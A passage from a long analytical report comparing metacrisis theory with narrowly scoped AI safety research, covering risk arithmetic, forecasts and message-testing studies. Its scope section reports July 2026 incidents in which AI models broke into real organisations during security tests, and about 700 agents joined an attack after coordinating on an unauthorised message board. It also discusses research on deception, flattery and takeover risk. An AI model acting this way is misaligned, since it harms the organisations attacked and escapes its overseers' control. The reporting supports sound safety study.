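Critics also object that a misaligned civilisation would not have made so many people healthier and richer. The Consilience Project replies that many measures of quality of life are falling even as people live longer, and that it is not clear whether global poverty is falling at all. Most of the evidence suggests that poverty has fallen. The World Bank estimates that the share of people in extreme poverty dropped from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth, although the decline is smaller at higher poverty lines.

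The historical evidence for misalignment is mixed too. Wilberg lists Easter Island among the societies that wrecked their environment and then collapsed, but in 2024 geneticists who studied ancient DNA from the island reported no sign of a population collapse before Europeans arrived.

Still, progress so far does not make the future safe, because incomes can rise for decades while the chance of a nuclear war or an AI takeover also rises. That progress is much stronger evidence against the claim that civilisation as a whole works against human values than against the claim that rivalry makes powerful technology dangerous.

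### Does a narrow fix only buy time?

Schmachtenberger told Hagens that preventing an AI catastrophe would not prevent one caused by synthetic biology or ecological breakdown, so addressing individual risks gains very little time. The amount of time gained depends on how large each risk is.

Ord's guesses are very different. He puts all existential risk over a century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten. If the risks are independent, eliminating the risk from AI would lower the total from 16.7% to about 7%. If the same odds applied every century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 400 years with the risk from AI and about 900 without it. If the one in six were instead made up of ten equal risks, eliminating one would lower the total only to about 15.1%. Schmachtenberger is right that any constant risk will eventually end a civilisation, but that is no reason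 to neglect the largest risk now.

Some narrow fixes have also lasted. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals, used mainly in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040. Governments did this without ending capitalism or rivalry between states. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to switch, while chemical companies found they could sell substitutes.

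Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the 20th century. The World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, and the last natural infection occurred ten years later. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War.

Both successes were followed by new problems, which fits Schmachtenberger's theory. Manufacturers replaced many of the ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The Soviet Union secretly worked to turn smallpox into a weapon, one that became more dangerous as countries stopped vaccinating. But governments used another narrow fix to deal with the hydrofluorocarbons, amending the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to cut them as well.

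Other narrow fixes have failed because incentives worked against them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, but the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and global emissions kept rising. The 1972 convention against biological weapons did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after signing. Schmachtenberger's own example is the founding of AI companies to make AI safer. OpenAI began as a non-profit with that aim, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic for similar reasons, but he argues that competition drew both companies into the AI race. He exaggerated when he called OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, but this does not affect his point.

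The successful agreements changed the incentives around one problem without changing most others. Small groups can sometimes change incentives in this way too. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* discusses Alexander's imaginary society, where everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day because everyone else will kill anyone who objects. It argues that a family could privately agree to stop and then persuade its friends, until the rule collapsed. But AI developers in rival countries mostly lack the trust that family members have in one another. Schmachtenberger accepts that agreements are a way out of such traps, but thinks the main difficulty is knowing whether the other side is keeping its word.

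Defenders of the theory have a good reply to the ozone comparison, which is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Ozone-destroying chemicals had limited uses, and companies could replace them. AI can help almost anyone with almost any task, so every company and army has a reason to want more of it. Software that helps chemists find medicines can also help them find poisons. Smallpox eradication also differs from limiting AI, because nobody stood to make a fortune from keeping the disease in circulation.

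This makes a ban on all AI unrealistic, but an agreement could be limited to the few developers able to train the most capable systems and their chip suppliers. Control would be much harder once people could copy such a system freely.

Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, and people made it much safer with fuses and wiring standards, without reforming the economy. These measures did not reduce emissions from power stations. A faulty wire endangers the customer who pays for it, whereas emissions mostly harm other people. AI has both kinds of problem. Companies have a reason to fix a system that annoys their customers, but much less reason to delay a profitable one that puts everyone else at risk. So AI safety needs some change in incentives, but a law or treaty about AI could provide it.

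### Can anyone change the generator in time?

Even people who like the theory worry that cultural and political reform may come too late if AI far more capable than humans arrives within a few years, as some forecasters expect. Defenders reply that such AI may take much longer to arrive, that culture can change quickly, and that AI itself could speed up reform. The first reply is a sensible reason for a few people to prepare for a slower future. The other two are weaker. Fashions and slang change much faster than institutions. For example, British campaigners formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787, but Parliament did not vote to abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833. AI could also help governments and companies resist reform.

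Vagueness makes the problem of time worse. What Is Emerging's *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025) quotes Daniela Bomatter describing the third attractor as one of many similar visions, including Game B, Metamodern Society and Regenerative Civilization. A legislator couldn't tell from any of these names what to vote for. Sympathisers answer that the field is young and that people in it are still working out what the problem is. That justifies paying for some research, but a campaign has to demand something specific.

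Other critics doubt that one solution to all five problems exists, since five specialised solutions seem easier to find. A defender can reply that the solution could be several reforms that reinforce one another, or one reform that people copy from problem to problem. Both are possible, but a plan that depends on more parts working has more ways to fail.

Schmachtenberger admitted to Hagens that the prospects did not look good. His most practical suggestion was an agreement to slow AI down while people work out the rest. A campaign focused only on AI could make the same demand. Wilberg divides the path to a third attractor into triage, transition and the long term, and stopping the most urgent AI risks would fit under triage. Someone who accepts the theory and thinks time is short therefore has good reason to start with AI alone.

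### What would change for AI safety researchers

Wilberg himself thinks metacrisis theory adds only modestly to AI governance research. He judges that researchers in the field already know about the range of catastrophic risks, Moloch and the special dangers of AI. He sees the theory's main contributions as the idea of a misaligned civilisation and the search for a third attractor. He also notes that metacrisis theorists tend not to work out policy in detail.

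Researchers who followed *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* would spend more time studying how AI and other crises amplify each other, and which global systems AI could most easily disrupt. They would treat reform of economic and political institutions as part of alignment, and look more favourably on market intervention. They would also worry as much about authoritarian control as about uncontrolled races, so they would do more work on AI-enabled coups, AI advisers that improve public decisions, and AI systems that help people cooperate.

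AI safety researchers are well placed to do the last of these. They understand the systems involved, and groups such as Forethought and the Cooperative AI Foundation have already begun this work. But a researcher could study AI-enabled coups without believing in a common root, because coups are dangerous whether or not there is one. The theory makes the most difference to redesigning markets and democracies, which is where AI researchers have the least expertise.

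Very little of this work requires anyone to address soil, fisheries or emissions. The main exception is the question of what AI should be aligned to, which Wilberg answers with the biosphere as well as human values. Schmachtenberger goes further, arguing that only a group devoted to the thriving of all life could safely build a superintelligence. He also thinks no finite list of measures could capture that goal, which gives engineers very little they could implement.

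## Tractability: whether a narrower problem is easier to solve

Most technical AI safety researchers start from the other end and choose a problem small enough to work on, leaving fisheries and electoral reform to other people. The case for decoupling research in this way rests on four premises:

1. Researchers can separate the problem of making AI safe from its surroundings.
2. Companies and governments will use a solution that researchers find in isolation.
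3. Specialists who work on one problem make faster progress than people who work on several linked ones.
4. Broad social reform would arrive too late to affect the most dangerous AI systems.

Someone could reject one of these claims and still favour decoupling. Broad reform might arrive in time, for example, but cost far more than technical work. The case for decoupling is much weaker if AI safety has no clear boundary, or if nobody will use what the researchers find.

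### When a problem can stand alone

In his 1962 paper *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, offered a way to judge whether a problem has a usable boundary. The blog post *Complex systems* (2011) explains that a system is decomposable, in his terms, if its behaviour is the sum of what its parts do independently. It is nearly decomposable if the parts affect each other, but only slightly compared with the workings of the whole.

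Simon's example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions inside each room. Heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. For an hour or so, an engineer can study one room and ignore the others. Over several days, the engineer needs to know the average temperature of the neighbouring rooms, but not the temperature in every corner.

For AI, the idea looks like this:

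change in AI risk per year = effect of conditions inside the AI field + ε × effect of conditions outside it

where ε (epsilon) is the strength of the link between the two. AI safety is nearly decomposable if the second term is small next to the first. The length of time matters too. An outside condition that raises AI risk by 1% a year raises it by about 2% in two years and 16% in 15. So someone who expects dangerous AI soon can ignore links that someone who expects it in the 2040s can't.

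An AI researcher loses little by ignoring climate change if Ord is right that it adds only about a tenth to the risk from AI. It is harder to tell whether researchers can ignore rivalry between great powers, because nobody has a good estimate of its effect. AI companies clearly can't be separated from the problem, since they decide what to train and how long to test it.

*Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that Simon's 1962 account leaves out non-linear effects. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start can lead to large differences later, so a weak link can still have a large effect. A drought could in principle start a quarrel that ends in an arms race, but nobody could say in advance which drought would, so this possibility doesn't help a researcher choose what to study besides AI. Chaos also makes broad reforms hard to control.

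### The sociotechnical objection

Many critics think that AI researchers define the safety problem much too narrowly, around the model itself. The best-known statement of this view is *AI safety on whose terms?*, which Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published in Science in 2023. They noted reports that big AI companies were investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought the main technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats a machine and the people and organisations around it as one system, could limit either present or future dangers.

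Dobbe (2025) gives the engineer's version of the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the *International AI Safety Report*, which surveyed the field with 96 experts. He draws on system safety, a discipline that has dealt with hazardous software for decades. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the model, the software that runs it, the operators, the people it affects and the aims of the organisation that uses it.

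Safety therefore differs from reliability. A diagnostic model could always do what its designers specified and still harm people because a hospital used it on patients the designers had never considered. An unreliable model might do no harm if a competent doctor checked every answer. Dobbe concludes that engineers can design safety into systems but never into models alone, and he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He finds some support in the experts' own survey, where they admit that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, and that competition leads companies to give risk management a lower priority.

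Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger made a similar argument before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. The government was hiring technical experts to assess the risks of advanced AI. Vallor and Luger replied that engineers working alone had designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and so built cars in which women died at higher rates. Other engineers had made pulse oximeters that measured blood oxygen less accurately on dark skin, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the devices failed to detect dangerously low levels in some patients. Vallor and Luger also argued that some questions about AI safety have no technical answer. If AI is to be kept in line with "our values and intentions", somebody has to decide whose, and engineers have no special authority to do so.

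These arguments show that AI safety needs more than computer scientists, but not that it needs to take on wider problems. To make cars safer for women, designers needed to learn more about women's bodies and test for them, but they did not need to end sexism first. America's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2022 that women in the front seats of older cars were about 18% more likely to die than men in similar crashes, compared with about 6% in cars from 2010 onwards. Much of the improvement came from better belts and airbags.

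The question of whose values AI should follow is more difficult. Technical researchers can reply that it hardly matters whose values a company chooses if nobody can make the system follow them. That is a good reason to do the technical work, though a tyrant could still use a perfect method of control. Society needs to know both whose values AI should follow and how to make it follow them, but different people can work on the two questions. Lazar doesn't reject technical research either. According to the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, he told a workshop that the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power.

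Dobbe connects AI to ecology in a short section on planetary crises, which mentions new fossil fuel projects to power data centres, deeper inequality, and attacks on democracy by technology billionaires. His ecological examples describe what AI does to the planet, and the method he recommends doesn't require engineers to repair that damage before they make an AI system safe. System safety engineers, too, have to draw a boundary around a hazard, but they include more than the model inside it.

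### Whether anyone will use the solution

A technique can work in the laboratory and make no difference outside it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that no field of technical research, including alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more closely would help both a careful hospital and a repressive police force.

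Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, adds that AI companies pay for much of the research meant to restrain them. This funding may steer researchers towards making advanced AI safe to release and away from asking whether anyone should build it. Pi gives examples of conflicts of interest but does not measure how much they have changed what researchers study.

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback supports both sides. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it in 2017, and most large AI companies later adopted it. So a solution from a small group of specialists spread through the industry without any change to the economy. But companies adopted it mainly because it made chatbots more useful, and more useful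 chatbots attracted more money and intensified competition.

Companies will probably use safety methods that improve their products, but they have much less reason to use one that delays a release by six months. They may not adopt such a method unless a law requires it. This weakens the case for purely technical work, but it only slightly weakens the case for keeping AI safety separate from wider social and ecological problems, because the law could deal with AI alone.

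### What specialists have achieved

The review of 383 papers by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh gives some idea of what specialists choose to work on. They searched the Web of Science and Scopus databases on 1 November 2023, and found more papers by following citations from 11 influential ones. From 2,783 candidates, they excluded papers with no clear safety motive and those that applied only to one very specific use.

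Noise and outliers were the most common of the eight types of risk, followed by a lack of monitoring and badly specified systems. The least common was undesirable behaviour, the type closest to the fear of an AI takeover. It includes research on whether a system would accept correction or what it might do if it could change its own code. A map of the words that appeared together showed four clusters. The largest concerned people and society, including trust and accountability. The others covered systems that learn by trial and error, the accuracy of classifiers, and deliberate attacks on models.

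Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety grew out of ordinary engineering safety and should welcome people with many motives. Their evidence supports the first part well, at least for published research up to 2023. It also shows that a researcher can work on a well-defined safety problem without holding any view on extinction, let alone ecology. But they counted papers, which doesn't measure whether narrow research made anyone safer.

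Specialists may gather around well-defined problems because they can make meaningful progress on them, or because such problems are easy. The forum post *The Field of AI Alignment* takes the second, harsher view, comparing most AI safety researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It says they avoid the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives. The post mostly assumes this and admits that many people will disagree.

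The evidence on how quickly narrow problems can be solved is much better. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues from Anthropic's fellowship programme published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI systems work as alignment researchers. Each system proposed training methods and data to reduce a known fault in a model, such as deception or flattery, without making the model much less capable. Public benchmarks for measuring the faults already existed.

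The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults that the team chose. They also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the AI systems human ideas to start from did not help. The comparison somewhat favoured the AI systems, because it set single human attempts against the strongest automated results. Still, this is a striking success for decoupled research, achieved without requiring wider social reform.

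However, people already knew how to measure those faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that the rest of the field may be different because it includes vague tasks that are hard to check, such as judging whether all the evidence together shows that a new system is safe. AIs doing this work could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even if no AI tried to sabotage it. Developers would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe, which is worse than knowing that they had failed.

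So bounded problems do seem easier, but success on them may also be a reason to work on other problems. If software can reduce measurable faults with few resources, an extra human specialist adds less by working on those faults. That person might do more good on tasks that nobody knows how to score, some of which involve companies and governments.

### Targeted and broad interventions

An easier problem isn't always a better one to work on. Effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing the most good with limited resources, usually compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Put as a formula:

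good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The terms on the right measure scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Narrowing a problem usually raises tractability and lowers scale. If a researcher narrows the problem from "prevent an AI catastrophe" to "make this model lie less on this benchmark", progress may become 50 times easier, but solving the problem may do only a hundredth as much good, which would make the narrower problem half as good a choice.

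Neglectedness favours targeted work. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* reports an argument from Ord that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more money than targeted ones. Suppose broad reform has twice as much at stake as AI safety and responds equally well to a given percentage increase in funding, but gets 10,000 times as much money. An extra dollar for broad reform would then do 1/5,000 as much good as an extra dollar for AI safety. This is a strong argument against giving to education in general, but a much weaker one against specific institutional work that few people fund, such as hiring technical staff for an AI regulator.

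Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later made grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, introduced the distinction between broad and targeted interventions in his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). In his version, broad interventions, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail, while targeted ones, such as stopping an asteroid, do not. Many efforts fall in between.

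Beckstead thought narrow and broad interventions suited different circumstances. A specific threat of extinction is a good target because people can work on it without knowing much else about the future, and because governments and markets do too little about it. Smaller changes to the course of history are much harder to plan. Nobody could have predicted the lasting influence of Jesus's life, for example. People who hope for many small improvements might therefore do better to raise the general level of education, science or politics. Beckstead concluded that nobody knew how broad or narrow the best interventions were.

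In his best-known argument for broad work, quoted on the EA Forum, someone in 1500 reads a novel about a telephone and wants future people to have rapid communication. Drawing telephones would be useless. This person would do better to become a teacher or defend scientists from persecution, and leave later generations to invent the telephone. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a similar point about someone in 1500 who wanted to prevent the end of the world and spent his life studying the Devil.

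Ord answered that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the middle of the 20th century, so earlier centuries are a poor guide. Someone in 1500 had no serious risk to target, whereas AI researchers in 2026 can run experiments on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. The telephone argument is also about acting centuries ahead. *Can we know what to do about AI?* discusses a more modest version, about how anyone could usefully target AI that might arrive in the second half of this century. That was a fair worry when advanced AI seemed distant, but it gets weaker as the systems get closer. Beckstead himself had become less sceptical of targeted work by 2017, according to *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017).

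Broad work can lead to safer AI by many separate paths, an advantage that is easy to overlook in this debate. Writing on the EA Forum distinguishes the number of paths from the number of steps in each. Suppose a path from better political institutions to safer AI has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. That path works about 3% of the time, but if there are 20 independent paths of this kind, the chance that at least one works is about 47%. A targeted project with one path of two such steps has a 25% chance.

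That argument holds only if the paths are independent. If all 20 depend on the same three steps, such as a government noticing the danger, passing a law and enforcing it against a powerful company, the chance of success can't exceed 12.5%, however many paths there are. A funder would then do better to work directly on those steps, which is fairly targeted work on institutions.

### The deadline argument

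If a reform of political institutions began now, in October 2026, and took 15 years, it would finish in late 2041. Whether that is too late depends on when dangerous AI arrives, and forecasts of that date differ widely.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Median date | Share of the reform complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An automated coder | Mid-2028 | About 12% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 | 40% |
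| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | All, nine years earlier |

These forecasts are of different things. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave his date for an automated coder in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, written with Eli Lifland and Halstead. Such a system could take over the programming at an AI company, which might greatly speed up AI research, but it would not necessarily be able to threaten anyone. Metaculus collects forecasts from the public, while the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It gave them a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave only an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Someone could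 therefore accept both 2028 and 2050 without contradiction.

Whether the reform is a better choice than technical work depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose the reform would cut the risk from AI by 10% if it finished in time and do nothing otherwise, while a technical programme of the same cost would cut the risk by 3% whenever AI arrived. The reform is then the better choice if there is more than a 30% chance that dangerous AI arrives after 2041. If AGI arrives this century, the institute's median of 2050 implies a chance of over 50%. Someone who expects an automated coder in 2028 and rapid progress after that would probably put the chance well below 30%.

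The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to give the shorter forecasts more weight, but not to ignore the longer ones, since a system that does well on benchmarks may still be unable to do a whole job.

Two facts weaken the deadline argument even if AI arrives soon. First, some reforms take much less than 15 years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024, although many of its duties were to apply later. Second, technical research also takes time. A student who starts a five-year doctorate this autumn will finish in 2031, which is too late if the shortest forecast is right.

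The date when AGI arrives can also change. Pi objects that AI safety researchers treat AGI as inevitable, and points out that governments have limited research on nuclear weapons and human embryos. A successful agreement to slow AGI development would give every other kind of work more time, but it would help people seeking broad reform only if the slowdown came first.

### Problems that research may not solve

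Some decoupled research may also miss the deadline. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), Michael Dickens considers the dangers that would remain even if developers could make AI do what they wanted, including misuse, permanent mass unemployment, gradual disempowerment, the welfare of AI systems and serious moral error. Some of these resemble philosophical problems on which people have made little progress in 300 years. He argues that if AI that could transform the world arrives within a decade, the usual approach of writing a research agenda and funding people to follow it won't solve these problems in time.

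There are also several such problems, and failing to solve even one could be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose there are eight, each with an independent 90% chance of being solved. The chance of solving all eight is then 43%. Research that raised the chance for one problem to 95% would increase the overall chance to about 45%, while a measure that raised it to 95% for all eight would increase the overall chance to 66%.

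Dickens therefore looks for measures that help with every problem at once. He considers research into which topics matter most, a pause in AI development, building human-level AI first and using it to solve the other problems, and steering more advanced AI towards solving them. He prefers a pause, though he doubts that anyone can achieve one. Even if AI systems as capable as people could do whatever research people could have done, companies and governments would still have to act on the answers, and people have often ignored good moral arguments when acting on them would cost money.

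His argument counts against relying on technical research, but it doesn't imply that people should campaign more widely on social problems. Someone who accepts it might care about unemployment, animals and democracy and still make only one demand, about AI.

### How wide the scope must be

Incidents made public in July 2026 show what can go wrong when the problem is defined too narrowly. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been misconfigured. One of the models, Mythos 5, created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

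Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another security test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. In Simon's terms, its engineers mistakenly thought they had built a decomposable system.

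Better alignment might have prevented both incidents, because a model with the right aims would have stopped when it detected that its target was real. A correct configuration, an outside inspection of the test or stronger security at the organisations the models attacked might also have prevented them. These other remedies support Dobbe's view that a model's safety depends on the people and organisations around it, and a researcher who studied only the models would have missed them.

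One way to set the boundary is to ask whether a solution would fail because of something left outside it. By this test, AI safety research has to include the companies that build AI, how they run tests, the computer systems their models can reach, and the regulators who might inspect them. It also has to include rivalry between companies and between governments, which can lead developers to skip a safety measure that works. Those who take gradual disempowerment seriously have reason to add labour markets and elections.

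Ecology is mostly outside the narrower problem of AI safety. Soil, fisheries and the climate did not contribute to the July incidents, and ecological restoration would not have made the tests safer. Electricity supply is the most plausible exception. An AI researcher might need to know how many data centres a country's grid can support, but could get that figure from an energy analyst.

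## Influence: which AI harms move the public to act

A campaign for AI safety can appeal to concerns outside the technical problem. Water use has little to do with whether an AI system escapes human control, but worry about water might still lead people to demand safer AI. Campaigners may therefore have reason to link the two issues, even if researchers have little reason to work on them together.

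Most people already favour regulation. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a 2026 survey of 2,774 British adults, found that 85% want stronger AI safety laws. In a King's College London survey, reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. But few people treat AI as a priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Campaigners therefore need a message that gets people to act more than they need one that wins agreement.

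### Social Change Lab's trial

The most relevant experiment is a randomised trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. It had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms from a set of 11 and measured how willing they were to act. Participants could also sign a real petition for AI regulation.

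The lab combined its results into an index of how strongly each harm mobilised people. Environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, reports these figures but doesn't explain how the lab built the index or give the raw effects or margins of error.

Without the raw effects, the index is hard to interpret. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab rescaled its results so that the strongest harm scored 100. Suppose it did so like this:

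index = 100 × (rise in willingness to act for this harm) ÷ (rise for the strongest harm)

Suppose people who read nothing about AI rate their willingness to act at an average of 4.00 out of 7. If reading about the environment raised that to 5.00 and reading about extinction raised it to 4.14, the scores would be 100 and 14. But the scores would be the same if the two averages were 4.10 and 4.014. A campaigner should rewrite their leaflets in the first case but could ignore the difference in the second.

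Over a quarter of participants signed the petition, which is impressive for a real action. But that figure pools everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show that people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction. The groups may also have been fairly small. If the lab divided participants evenly among the 11 harms, each group had about 315 people, and two groups' signing rates would have to differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

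Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act if they thought the harm was happening now, or if they were worried about others. However, the lab randomised what people read, not how angry they felt, and people who are already inclined to protest may get angry more easily. Before it ran the trial, the lab had also written in an opinion article for Waging Nonviolence (2025) that anger is a key ingredient of movements. The finding may still be right, but other researchers should test it.

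Reading about AI in warfare reportedly raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction itself did, which complicates the case against talking about extinction. Perhaps people take the danger more seriously once they can picture how it would happen. If so, the extinction message may have failed partly because it didn't explain how AI could cause extinction.

Social Change Lab, which found environmental harms to be the most mobilising, has a founder who worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. It also wants its work to help campaigners, as it said in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, which planned experiments in Britain and the United States. Its preferences could have affected the result, though random assignment and a registered plan limit how much.

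The forum post also cites evidence from outside the survey. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026, which the post treats as a protest about extinction, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. The march was also a coupled event, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, with marchers whose concerns included labour, art and democracy. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, organised it with Pull the Plug, a newer group whose founders include a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI's previous London protest had drawn only a few dozen people, so one could equally cite the march as a modest success for coupling.

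### Jobs and children in the United States

Extinction also came last in an American study, though the study used a weaker kind of test. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

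This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. A message scores above zero if respondents pick it as the best more often than as the worst. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children second, with weapons some way behind. The messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Existential risk scored lowest overall, though it came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

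The scores are relative, and Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that could show whether all 18 messages, or none, would move people to act. Each theme was also tested with only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average.

The test also relied on people to predict their own behaviour, which they often do badly. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes a randomised trial with Extinction Rebellion that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, Shreedhar reports that urgent instructions paired with images of climate damage got the best results, although people had said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them.

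Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar gap in their focus groups. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. That may be why job loss did best in the American test but only moderately well in the British trial.

The two studies overlap less than their shared conclusion about extinction suggests:

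| Harm | Social Change Lab's index, Britain | Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 | Not tested |
| Job loss | 58 | First of six |
| Damage to relationships | 38 | Not tested separately |
| Harm to children | No separate score for AI companions | Second of six |
| Extinction | 14 | Last of six |

Ecological harm did best in the British trial, but the American team didn't test it, so all the experimental support for leading with ecology comes from one trial in one country. There is more evidence for talking about jobs. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* fits the American results well, since it links AI safety to work and children but leaves out the climate.

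Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious motive to make the extinction message look weak. But they favour the strategy their results support.

### Why extinction comes last

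Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor performance of extinction messages:

- Mortality avoidance. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them or holding on to what they already believe.
- Exponential growth bias. People underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, so a warning that AI could soon improve very fast seems unrealistic.
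- The self-reference effect. People remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI. The first explanation is the most doubtful. It draws on terror management theory, and when many laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments in a project called Many Labs 4, they failed to reproduce the effect.

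People can also think about extinction when the cause is familiar. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) asked people in Britain to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear and similar weapons in 42%, pandemics in 37% and AI in only 9%. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected both public opinion and policy. If fear of death were the main barrier, that warning should have failed too. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War.

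That answer is reasonable, but it means the barrier could weaken as people see AI systems behave dangerously. Both message experiments took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* notes that such incidents made fears about losing control of AI seem less remote. An extinction message might do better now, especially if it began by describing the attack.

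It isn't clear whether public worry about losing control of AI has fallen. The forum post's author cites Seismic for a drop from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite Seismic's survey among other polls, say concern has held steady at about 60%. The polls may have asked different questions. Until someone explains the difference, campaigners shouldn't use the drop as evidence that talking about extinction backfires.

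### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Critics have long argued that extinction warnings draw attention away from what AI is already doing to people. Blake Richards and three co-authors made a version of this argument in the magazine Noema. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn’t* singles out their article as a rare attempt to explain how the distraction would work. They argue that people and institutions have limited attention, so they cannot treat every risk as a priority.

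Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three pre-registered experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and then measured their concerns. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

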